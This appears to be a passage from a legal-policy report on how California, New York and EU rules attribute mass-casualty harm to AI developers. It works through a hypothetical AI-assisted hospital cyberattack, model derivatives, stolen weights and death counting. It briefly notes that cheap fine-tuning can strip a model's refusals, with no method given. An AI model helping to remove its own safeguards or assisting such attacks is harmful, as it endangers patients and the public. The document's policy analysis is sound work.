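Hilbert argues that courts have always divided fault by a rule instead of calculating each party's precise probability of causing the harm, and he offers no formula. His layers help divide A's share between the company that trained it and a company that deployed it. They are less useful for dividing the harm between A and B, which come from separate supply chains and are linked only by the attacker's use of both. Where a court cannot separate the contributions, Hilbert relies on joint and several liability. He has given expert testimony in litigation over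 AI and social media algorithms, so he has some stake in how courts treat these claims.

For harms involving many suppliers, he suggests borrowing from Superfund, the US law on cleaning up toxic sites. He describes each polluter as liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. In practice the law can be harsher, and a polluter that cannot show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm may owe the whole cost. A threshold clause could adopt this harsher rule by counting every death against a model that materially contributed, unless its developer proved a smaller share. This would give developers a reason to keep good logs, though developers of open-weight models might not have any.

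Hilbert also discusses compensation funds. The US vaccine fund makes about 60 percent of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that a vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay the hospital victims' families without deciding whether A or B mattered more. But if every developer paid at the same rate, the fund would do little to reward developers for making safer models, and its payments would not establish whether any model had passed a casualty threshold.

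California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and rely on comparative fault. A's developer could therefore still blame the attacker or the maker of B.

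Other proposals would put liability mainly on one party. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm they cause. Strict liability removes the dispute over whether a developer was careful, so the causal test matters more. If a court read "cause" as requiring but-for causation, developers of interchangeable models could still escape liability.

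De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare holding the developers of AI systems liable with holding their operators liable. In their economic model, making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. They studied false outputs, not attacks, but the same reasoning applies to a company that cannot observe the activity of a model it deploys. Giving that company a large share of the liability would do little to prevent harm.

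### Chains of AI agents

An AI agent can pass work to other agents, which adds contributors that no human chose individually. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that one agent might distribute a task across thousands of subagents. According to the article, no human could then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

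Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose mapping the people, companies and AI systems in such a chain on a causal graph. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. A court would examine each system's goals, ability to predict consequences and safety design as proxies for intent, foresight and care, and would use the graph to trace fault back to developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This method could help a judge organise the evidence, but the judge would still have to decide how much fault each connection represents.

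*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) calculates each agent's share of responsibility after an outcome. It models agents as players in a game with random outcomes and divides responsibility using the Shapley value. It also shows how to find stable strategies when agents trade off responsibility against expected reward. A designer could use this to make agents avoid harmful actions, but an agent trained to reduce its own Shapley share might do so by bringing in redundant partners, which would lower each agent's share and leave the harm just as likely.

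These calculations also need a baseline for each agent. *MACIE* compares an agent's learned behaviour with a baseline policy. Suppose an attack needs three agents, one to find a flaw in the network, one to exploit it and one to convert a file passed between them. If the baseline is an agent that does nothing, removing any of the three stops the attack, and each receives one-third of the responsibility. If the baseline is an ordinary program that can convert files, the third agent adds nothing and receives no share, and the other two receive half each.

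## Fine-tuned versions, distilled models and combined software

A third party made model B in the hospital case by fine-tuning model C, so some of the help B gave the attacker may be due to C's developer. Laws on frontier models divide responsibility between the developer of the original model and those who modify it mainly by how much computing power each used. A regulator can check that figure fairly easily, but it doesn't show who made the model dangerous.

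### Copies and new models under SB 1047

SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible for some altered models and treated others as new models. "Covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies, copies changed in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer.

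Earlier wording set the fine-tuning limit relative to the original model's training compute. According to thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, developers who let others fine-tune a model had to tell them enough about its training that they could "divide by four" and see whether they had passed the limit. The later limit of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30 percent of the compute used to train the smallest covered model, but only 3 percent for a model trained with ten times as much.

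A party became a developer only if it exceeded the limit on its own. If one company spent $8 million fine-tuning C and a second spent $8 million fine-tuning the result, neither became a developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting a run to avoid the rule.

The bill is less clear about cheap fine-tuning. The California Legislature's official print defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $40,000 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

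| Fine-tuning run | Class under the literal text | Who is responsible, according to *Guide to SB 1047* |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 × 10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Neither | Original developer |
| Under 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | Derivative | Original developer |
| Over 3 × 10^25 operations, $10 million or less | Neither | Original developer |
| Over 3 × 10^25 operations, over $10 million | New covered model | Fine-tuner |

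This was probably a drafting mistake. The June 2024 proposal, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), had no cost condition for derivatives. Calvin explains that the August amendments added the $10 million floor so that people who did a little fine-tuning would have no duties. The drafters seem to have put the same words into both definitions, although only the definition of a new covered model needed them.

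Ignoring the cost condition for derivatives would fix the first row of the table but not the third, where the run is too large to count as a derivative and too cheap to count as a new covered model. Falling prices would have made both problems worse. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, and the literal definition covers fine-tuning runs that cost between $10 million and $30 million. If prices fell by two-thirds, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost only $10 million, and the definition would cover no fine-tuning runs.

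Law firms interpreted the definition differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the literal wording, and Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) described derivatives as including copies "whether or not they have been modified". Kilpatrick's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* (2024) mentioned only unmodified copies and changes unrelated to fine-tuning. Covington's blog, Inside Global Tech, wrote that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, but the bill makes that figure an upper limit.

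Even on the literal reading, C's developer might still have been responsible for B, because C could have been the covered model that materially enabled the harm. The cyberattack clause referred to precise instructions from "a model", which did not have to be a covered one, so B could have given them. The developer's testing procedure also had to assess the risks of post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include any fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

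The state would still have had to show that C made a difference to the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would consider whether the harm would have happened without the developer's act (but-for causation), so C's developer could have argued that, without C, B's maker would have fine-tuned another open model.

### SB 53 and New York's rule on distillation

SB 53 has no category for derivatives. To decide whether a model is a frontier model, it adds the computing power used in the original training run to that used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification "the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. If C was a frontier model, B apparently is one too, however little computing power B's maker added.

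However, B's maker may not be a frontier developer. In AGORA's copy of the act, that term covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier threshold. Someone who spends $40,000 on fine-tuning uses far less than that, so B could be a frontier model whose maker has no duties under the act.

Two companies can also train a model past the threshold together when neither does so alone. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but on the most natural reading, neither company used enough to be a frontier developer.

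C's developer could still be responsible under SB 53 for harm done with B. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a developer's deployment of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", without requiring both to be the same model. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for modification, so releasing C's weights could contribute materially to an incident involving B. But C's developer has to report only incidents pertaining to "its" frontier models, and could deny that B is one of them.

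The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act defines knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The smaller model may contain none of the larger one's weights, so it need not be a copy. It may also take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which would leave it outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

New York's 2025 text treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its compute cost exceeded $5 million. According to AGORA's copy, "compute cost" meant the cost of the final training run, so money spent generating answers from the larger model might not have counted. The rule applied only to models distilled from a frontier model that qualified by its own size and cost, so it did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model.

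The duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A start-up that distilled C for $6 million would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. C's developer might have been a large developer, but the state would have had to link the harm to that developer's own use, storage or release of C. New York has since amended the act to align it with SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

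### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when somebody who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

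For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU limit is about 3.3 × 10^25, close to SB 1047's figure. For a model trained with ten times as many operations, the EU limit is also ten times as high, whereas SB 1047's would have stayed the same. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the EU limit.

Freshfields reports that if a modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the limit for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. Someone who adds 5 × 10^24 operations to a systemic-risk model trained with 10^26 is well below a third of the true figure but above the substitute limit. They could become a provider only because the original company kept its training details secret.

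If a modification passes the EU limit, the modifier becomes a responsible party, but Slaughter and May notes that the original provider may also have to comply. The modifier's duties usually cover only the modification, but for a model with systemic risk they include all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original provider can't restart the process by fine-tuning its own model, since any later development by that provider is part of the same model's life cycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

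### Why computing power is a poor measure of danger

A model gets most of its abilities from its initial training, while its refusals can depend on a much smaller amount of later training. Researchers have repeatedly found that a little fine-tuning can weaken or remove those refusals, for a tiny fraction of what the initial training cost. Someone who does this to an open-weight model may make it far more useful to attackers without approaching any of the limits.

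The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed the problem in 2024. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, for the training of GPT-4. OpenAI had suggested that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token of fine-tuning for every 65 million of training. On these figures, a limit of 30 percent is far above the amount of fine-tuning that starts to change a model's behaviour, though such a change need not be dangerous.

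Fine-tuning can also use a lot of computing and add little danger. A company that used 4 × 10^25 operations to teach C better Finnish would have become the developer of a new covered model under SB 1047, provided the run cost enough. If someone then used the model to help design a chemical weapon, the knowledge might have come entirely from C's original training.

Lawmakers use computing power partly because a company can calculate it in advance and know whether the rules will apply. That is a good reason to use it to decide who must publish a safety framework, but a weak reason to use it to decide who answers for 60 deaths, when investigators can examine what each party added. The EU's underlying test is whether a change to a model significantly alters its systemic risk. This leaves more room to consider each party's contribution, because removing safeguards could meet the test. Officials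 would lose that flexibility if they treated the one-third figure as the whole test.

### Models combined with other software

An attacker may combine a model with other software. Suppose the hospital's attacker builds an agent from chatbot A, a search tool and the ordinary scanner, gives it one instruction and leaves it to work. California's two texts use different tests to decide whether A's role in this system is enough to attribute the harm to A.

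SB 1047 excluded harm caused by a model combined with other software unless the model had materially improved the other software's ability to cause that harm. SB 53 excludes such harm unless the model materially contributed to the harm itself.

| What happens | SB 1047's exclusion | SB 53's exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A directs the scanner to the machine whose flaw lets the agent shut down the network | Does not apply | Does not apply |
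| The scanner and search tool find nothing useful, and A works out the shutdown commands itself | Applies, on a literal reading | Does not apply |
| A improves the scanner, but the agent gets in with a password the search tool found and a ready-made program does the damage | Does not apply | Applies |

The result in the second case is perverse, because SB 1047 excludes the harm on the ground that A did the work without the other tools. A court might avoid this result by finding that some program had to send A's commands and that A had contributed to that program's ability to do harm. It could also limit the exclusion to models that were idle parts of a larger system.

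In the third case, the difference would not have changed the outcome. The exclusion would not have applied, because A improved the scanner, but the deaths would still have counted under SB 1047 only if A had caused or materially enabled them.

SB 53's wording is better because it concerns what happened, though the exclusion may add little because the definition already requires a material contribution. The exclusion may matter mainly when the developer's conduct contributed to the harm but the model did not.

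### Establishing a model's parentage

These rules can assign B's harm to C's developer only if somebody can show that B came from C. B's maker may have named C when releasing B. If not, investigators can compare their weights. Light fine-tuning leaves most of the parent's weights close to their original values, while models trained independently usually start from different random numbers and end with very different weights.

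A statistical test can make this comparison more precise by calculating how often a resemblance at least as strong would arise by chance if the two models had been trained independently. A very low probability is evidence of common descent, but it doesn't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. Someone trying to hide a model's origin can rearrange its internal units without changing its answers, so a good test has to allow for that.

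Investigators who can't access the weights can test whether model B descends from model C by comparing their answers to many prompts. This is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because models trained on the same public text may answer alike. C's developer can also plant a fingerprint by training C to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If B gives the same answer, it probably descends from C. Further training may have erased the fingerprint, though, so its absence proves little. Distillation is harder to trace, since the new model's weights may not resemble the old one's.

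False matches become more likely as the number of candidates grows. If a test wrongly matches 1 percent of unrelated models, comparing B with 500 possible parents would produce about five false matches. Comparing B with C alone, because other evidence pointed to C, would carry a 1 percent risk of a false match if the two were unrelated. An error rate measured on lightly fine-tuned models is also a poor guide to the error rate on models that somebody has altered heavily or tried to disguise.

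### Models B and C in the hospital case

Suppose C's developer spent $150 million training it with 2 × 10^26 operations and released the weights. B's maker then spent $40,000 on fine-tuning. The table covers only who is responsible for B, not whether the attack meets each text's other conditions.

| Rule | B's maker | C's developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as its supporters explained it | No duties | Responsible for B as a derivative |
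| SB 1047, read literally | No duties | B is not a derivative, but C may have materially enabled the harm |
| SB 53 | Not a frontier developer | Releasing C may have contributed materially to an incident involving B |
| EU guidelines | Not a provider, by the one-third criterion | Remains C's provider |

B's maker has no duties under any of these rules, even if it removed C's safeguards on purpose. The victims' families could still sue it under ordinary tort law, but a small or anonymous maker might be unable to pay them.

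Whether C contributed materially depends on where B's dangerous abilities came from. If attackers succeed 10 percent of the time without AI, 12 percent with C and 25 percent with B, C's developer could argue that its model added only 2 points and that B's maker added the other 13.

Investigators could check this by testing a version of C with its refusals switched off. If attackers using that version also succeed 25 percent of the time, C already had the abilities and B's maker only made them available. C's contribution would then be hard to call trivial, and its developer should have expected someone to remove the refusals after it released the weights. If attackers still succeed only 12 percent of the time, the danger probably came from what B's maker added, such as a private collection of flaws in hospital equipment, even though the fine-tuning could cost the same $40,000 in both cases.

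## Harm done with stolen or leaked model weights

The third party that made model B could fine-tune model C because C's developer had released the weights. An attacker can also get weights by stealing them or by copying a set that someone else stole. He can then run the model on his own computers, where the developer cannot see or refuse his requests or shut the model down. Whether deaths caused with that copy count against the developer depends partly on one word in California's texts.

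### The word "storage"

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A developer whose weights are stolen has not deployed the model, because deploying means making it available to a third party. Without the word "storage", the developer could argue that nothing it did with the model contributed to the thief's attack. A stored model harms outsiders mainly when someone steals it or it escapes, so "storage" would cover almost nothing if a theft always meant that the developer had not contributed to the harm.

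The clause can apply even if the developer did not store the weights carelessly. On a literal reading, even storing them securely can contribute to the deaths, because nobody could have stolen weights that the developer had not kept. The main limit is that the risk must be foreseeable and material. A developer with excellent security could argue that the chance of theft was too small to be material.

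SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm unconnected with the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model. AGORA's text of the bill counts an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative even if the developer no longer controls it, so harm done with a stolen copy could be a critical harm.

SB 53 may have a gap when a developer shares weights with an outside tester. Its definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available mainly for development or evaluation. If a thief copies the weights from the tester's server, the developer has not deployed the model and can argue that the tester was storing it. The state's best reply is that arranging the tests was part of the model's development.

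### What the reporting rules miss

Suppose that on March 1 the developer of chatbot A discovers that someone has copied A's weights. On November 1 the attacker uses the copy to shut down the hospital network, and on December 1 investigators show the developer that the attacker used A.

| Rule | After the theft | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Report by March 4 if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | No clear duty, because the developer did not control the copy |
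| SB 53 | No report, because nobody has been hurt | Report by December 16 if the theft resulted in the deaths |
| EU code of practice | Report by March 6 | A separate deadline applies to deaths |

SB 1047 treated the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a possible incident in itself. The developer could dispute whether a theft by an unknown person demonstrably increased the risk, but that argument would be weak if the developer's own tests had found A dangerous without its filters. The bill was weaker on later incidents, because it required reports only of those affecting the covered model or derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the developer does not control a thief's copy. The Attorney General would have received an early warning in March but perhaps no report in December.

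SB 53 has the opposite weakness, because it treats unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out of the developer's systems), as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The state might not know for eight months that the weights had been stolen, when it could have been warning hospitals. The 24-hour rule on imminent danger does not clearly help, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses the danger, and a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet such an incident under this part of the definition. New York's RAISE Act words its 24-hour rule the same way, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, though it shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours.

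A's developer may not learn that it has anything to report, even after the attack. It has no logs from the attacker's computers, so it depends on investigators to identify the model. The developer could also argue that the theft did not "result in" the deaths, since those words suggest a but-for test and the attacker could have used model B instead.

In one respect, though, SB 53 covers more harm when the weights are stolen. The item on theft requires only one death or injury, and it does not require the kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack directed by a person falls outside that definition. Deaths from such an attack could still be reportable if the attacker used stolen weights, but might not be if he used a paid subscription to A.

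The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives providers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A theft of weights is hard to declare resolved, because nobody can be sure of having found every copy. If the provider continued to treat the theft as unresolved, it could report a later attack in one of these updates, which would connect the theft to the harm better than either of California's texts does.

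### Stolen cars and bulldozers

Tort law has dealt for decades with people who lose dangerous property to thieves. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), Mrs. Stanley had left her car on a San Francisco street with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it into a motorcyclist, Robert Richards. The California Supreme Court held that she owed Richards no duty to protect him from the thief's driving.

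Its main argument compared leaving the key in a car with lending the car. An owner who lends her car is not negligent unless she has reason to think the borrower is an incompetent driver, even though lending makes it certain that somebody else will drive and leaving the key creates only a chance of that. California had also capped an owner's liability for a borrower's driving, so with unlimited liability for a thief's driving, an owner would have been treated more harshly for creating the smaller risk.

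A developer could argue that if the law tolerates publishing a model's weights, it seems odd to hold a developer liable for losing the same weights. Publication makes it certain that strangers will have them, while poor security only makes it possible. But developers often withhold a model because they consider it too dangerous to publish, and the argument is much weaker for a model that nobody could have published responsibly.

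The rule in *Richards* has an exception for special circumstances. In the California Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a construction firm had parked two 26-ton bulldozers on a mesa. Three young men who had been drinking drove there, and two of them tried to start the machines. They could not start the one that had a proper lock, but they started the other. They could not stop it and abandoned it as it headed for a canyon. The bulldozer crossed a freeway, went through a house and injured the people inside.

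The court held that the firm had a duty to protect outsiders because people had climbed on the machines before, an uncontrolled bulldozer was extremely dangerous, and a simple lock would have prevented the accident. The young men's deliberate misconduct was not a superseding cause, because it was one of the hazards that made it careless to leave the bulldozer unlocked.

Nine years later, the California Supreme Court applied the exception to a truck in *Hergenrether v. East* (1964). Two roofers had left it overnight in a run-down part of Redding, unlocked and with the key inside. A thief drove it into an oncoming car, and the court restored the jury's verdicts for the two people he had injured. It relied on four facts in combination: the neighbourhood was lawless, many drunk people were there, the truck was left for a long time, and its size made it harder to drive than a car and able to do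 more damage. More generally, the court wrote that a greater risk, more serious potential injuries or an easier precaution could create a duty.

In later cases, the danger usually had to be specific. According to FindLaw's summary of the appeal in *Carrera v. Maurice J. Sopp & Son, No. B204911* (2009), a tow truck left with its key in a high-crime area met this requirement. In *Avis Rent a Car System, Inc. v. Superior Court (Koch)* (1993), the California Court of Appeal found that rental cars with keys in them at San Francisco's airport did not. In *Kiick v. Levias* (1980), the same court held that a general rise in car theft was not enough, and contrasted it with a parking lot where an attendant left keys in cars despite known thefts.

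The rule is still in force. In *Murphy v. Pina* (2025), a man took the key to a rental car from his grandmother's body shop and crashed the car 13 days later, seriously injuring his passenger. His grandmother had not noticed that the car was missing. The California Court of Appeal upheld judgment for her and the shop because they had no duty to protect the passenger from the theft and the driving that followed.

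By analogy, general warnings that spies want AI companies' secrets might not create a duty to people whom a thief later attacks with the model. Evidence that intruders had already entered the developer's network would support a duty much more strongly. So would evidence that the model could help with mass killing, since the court in *Richardson* gave great weight to the bulldozer's potential for harm.

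These cases decide whether victims can sue for negligence. SB 53's threshold clause does not mention a duty to the victims, so a developer that would win a negligence suit under *Richards* could still have materially contributed to the deaths.

### Stolen explosives and guns

Some courts impose liability for explosives without proof of carelessness. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978) concerned four young men who blew up a storehouse near Anchorage, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The storehouse held about 80,000 pounds of explosives, and the blast damaged buildings within two miles and some farther away.

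The court held the companies that leased and ran the storehouse strictly liable. Burglars had broken into their storehouses at least six times, so the explosion was not extraordinary enough to be a superseding cause. The court reasoned that businesses that create an unusual risk should bear the resulting loss instead of their neighbours.

If judges treated weights like explosives, good security would be no defense. But *Yukon* is a limited precedent because the explosives went off at the storehouse, and the risk of such an explosion is what made storing them dangerous. The court did not decide what the companies would have owed if the thieves had taken the explosives away and used them to bomb a hospital.

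Guns are a closer comparison because thieves use them elsewhere. In Jupin v. Kask (2006), Massachusetts's highest court allowed a negligence claim against a homeowner after a man with a history of violence took a gun from her house and fatally shot a police officer. She knew the man and let him come and go freely. A developer usually knows nothing about the thief, but it may know far more than a homeowner about how the stolen property could be misused.

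### How weights differ from stolen property

Stealing a model's weights by copying them leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for months. One stolen copy can become thousands, and deleting the copies that investigators find does not affect the rest. The weights may also pass through several people before reaching someone who uses the model to attack a hospital.

Copying increases the harm from one careless act, which strengthens the case for a duty, but it also makes proof harder. If A's weights have circulated online for a year, the hospital's attacker may have had no contact with the thief and may have decided to attack for reasons unrelated to the theft.

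Causation also depends on when the attack happens, because a stolen model's advantage shrinks as other models catch up. If the attacker uses A three years after the theft, he may have been able to download an equally capable model legally. In that case, A would fail the but-for test, even though it contributed to the attack.

The comparison with cars is weakest when the thief is a state. Such a theft may be easy to foresee but very hard to prevent, whereas a simple lock would have been enough in *Richardson*. SB 1047 required reasonable protections appropriate to the risks, including those from an "advanced persistent threat", its term for a skilled and well-funded adversary. A developer would therefore have had to take foreign intelligence services into account, but would not have been required to stop every attack.

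A state might keep the weights secret for its own use, or it might lose them too. If criminals then stole A from the state, the developer's loss and the state's loss would both have helped the hospital's attacker. Only A's developer would have duties under SB 53.

### Leaks and thefts so far

The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA models. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. That July, Meta itself released the weights of the next version, Llama 2. Training the original models took less than 1 percent of the computing power in California's threshold, so neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have covered them.

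The LLaMA case falls somewhere between release and theft. Meta chose to give the weights to many people outside the company and could not realistically stop each of them from making a copy. If a company shared a frontier model this way today, the state could argue that the company had deployed it, while the company could argue that it had provided the model only for evaluation.

A more recent theft involved Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. In one, the hackers reached development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig reports that they gained access to datasets and "other AI-related data". The Russian-language business site Inc. Russia reports more specifically that the company's November 9 statement listed model weights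 among the compromised information. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that the earlier intrusion had exposed partly built models.

None of these reports says the weights came from a frontier model. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, so some of the weights may already have been public. Even if some had come from a frontier model, SB 53 would not have required a report for the theft alone. The case also shows that a developer may have to rely on the security of another company and that company's supplier.

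Greig also describes hackers who steal access to models and resell it, which Google calls "LLMjacking". Some victims faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. Because these hackers do not get the weights, the provider can cut them off once it notices, which a developer cannot do to someone who has a copy of its weights.

### Open release, careless loss and theft despite strong security

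Suppose the hospital's attacker had a copy of A's weights and no other model, and that the copy raised his chance of success from 10 to 25 percent, as the chatbot does. A would give him the same answers whether its developer had published the weights, left them on an unprotected server, or lost them to a foreign state that defeated excellent security and then let them leak.

Before an attack, the three routes pose different risks because they differ in how likely the weights are to reach an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 100 percent with open release, 10 percent with careless storage and 1 percent with strong security. If 100 such attackers would use any available copy, A adds an expected 15 successful attacks with open release, 1.5 with careless storage and 0.15 with strong security. A developer assessing catastrophic risk should therefore treat the routes differently.

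Once the attacker has used a copy, those probabilities no longer affect what A contributed. If investigators find that he needed A, they have no reason to change that finding when they learn how he got it.

| Route | Developer's activity under SB 53 | What victims' families would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Deployment | The developer was careless to publish a model with A's abilities |
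| Careless loss | Storage | Special circumstances created a duty, and reasonable security would have stopped the thief |
| Theft despite strong security | Storage | A court should impose strict liability, as for explosives, because the developer was not careless |

The objection to treating the routes alike is that a developer that took every reasonable precaution against a foreign intelligence service is itself a victim when its weights are stolen. Attributing 60 deaths to its model puts it in the same position as a company that gave the weights away. That would be unfair if the count alone led to a fine, but much less so if it led to a report, because officials need to know what stolen models can do however well their developers guarded them.

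A rule that excluded harm done with stolen or leaked weights when the developer had been careful would also be slow to apply. Someone would have to judge the developer's security before deciding whether the incident was reportable, and California's reporting deadline is 15 days. Developers would have an incentive to describe a loosely controlled release as a theft.

A developer's conduct should matter when a court decides on penalties or damages, as it would have under SB 1047. A developer with reasonable protections would not have broken its security duty merely because a thief got through, so the deaths alone would have brought no penalty. A careless developer would have broken that duty, and California could have sought a penalty by proving that the violation either caused the deaths or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that left its server open could have denied causing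 the deaths if the thief was a foreign state that could have defeated reasonable security anyway. California could still have argued that the open server was an imminent risk.

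## Counting deaths and losses once a causal link is accepted

Every version of the hospital case so far has assumed that the attack killed 60 patients. In a real case, someone would have to establish that number, because patients die in large hospital networks every day from other causes. Proving that chatbot A contributed to the attack would not establish which deaths the attack contributed to.

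### How investigators link deaths to a cyberattack

In September 2020, hackers froze the servers at Düsseldorf's University Hospital, and an ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with an aortic aneurysm had to take her elsewhere. She died, and news outlets reported her death as the first from a cyberattack. Prosecutors considered charging the hackers with negligent manslaughter, but the Cologne prosecutor Markus Hartmann later concluded that the delay "was of no relevance to the final outcome" (Pressman 2020, *Fact check*).

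Hartmann's team consulted doctors, ordered an autopsy and reconstructed events minute by minute, according to a Wired article quoted in Schneier on Security's *On That Dusseldorf Hospital Ransomware Attack and the Resultant Death* (2020). He believed the woman would have died whichever hospital had admitted her. If he was right, her death would not count even under the weak reading of "materially contribute", because the attack did nothing to bring it about. In the hospital case, an investigator would have to repeat this work for everyone who died during the outage.

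A London hospital trust reached a different conclusion about a patient who died during the June 2024 cyberattack on Synnovis, which manages laboratories for the health service. BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) quotes the trust as finding "a number of contributing factors", including a long wait for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. The trust did not claim that the patient would have lived had the result arrived on time, so this death could meet a material-contribution test but fail the but-for test.

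Whether the Synnovis attack would exceed a threshold of 50 serious injuries also depends on the meaning of "serious injury", which SB 53 does not define. The BBC, citing the Health Service Journal, reports that patient care suffered in 170 incidents, of which one involved severe harm and 14 moderate harm. The attack would fall far below the threshold if only those 15 cases counted, and far above it if the low-harm cases counted too.

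Economists can estimate the deaths from many attacks without examining individual patients. *Hacked to Pieces*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, studied 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Using claims data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, the researchers compared patients who were in a hospital when the attack began with patients who had left in the previous five weeks. Patients still in hospital tend to be sicker than those who have left, so the researchers subtracted the difference between the same two groups at hospitals in the same state that were not attacked.

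In-hospital mortality at the attacked hospitals rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 20.7 percent, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The rise was 36 percent when the comparison group was hospitals that hackers attacked later. The published version puts the rise at 34 to 38 percent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Paubox, an email security company, reports that this version also uses that comparison group.

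An earlier version of this research estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years (SecureWorld, 2024). Across 74 attacks, that averages less than one Medicare death per attack. The true toll is probably higher, since younger patients die too, but an attack that killed 60 people would still be far worse than average.

### Counting people or counting excess deaths

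A 36 percent rise in deaths makes it very hard to count them one at a time. If 136 patients die when 100 would have died without the attack, about one in four of the deaths is excess, and the hospital's records may not show which ones. A court that applied the doubling-of-risk rule to each patient would find every time that the attack probably made no difference, so it would count no deaths even though 36 more people died than expected.

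If the 60 deaths in the hospital case were excess deaths after a rise of this size, about 227 patients would have died during the outage, compared with an expected 167. Chance alone can move a total of 167 by about 25 in either direction, so a fair estimate would be 60 excess deaths, with a range of 35 to 85. Treating that range as a bell curve gives roughly a 78 percent chance that the true number was above 50. This would satisfy the usual civil standard of proof, since SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths and does not require anyone to name the dead. But A's developer could rightly point out that the range includes totals well below the threshold.

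The counting method can greatly change a death toll. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the official toll stood at 64. That count relied on doctors to link deaths to the storm, but a death certificate could record heart failure and omit the power cut that had stopped the patient's treatment. Researchers at George Washington University, commissioned by the government, then estimated 2,975 excess deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. The government adopted their figure in August 2018.

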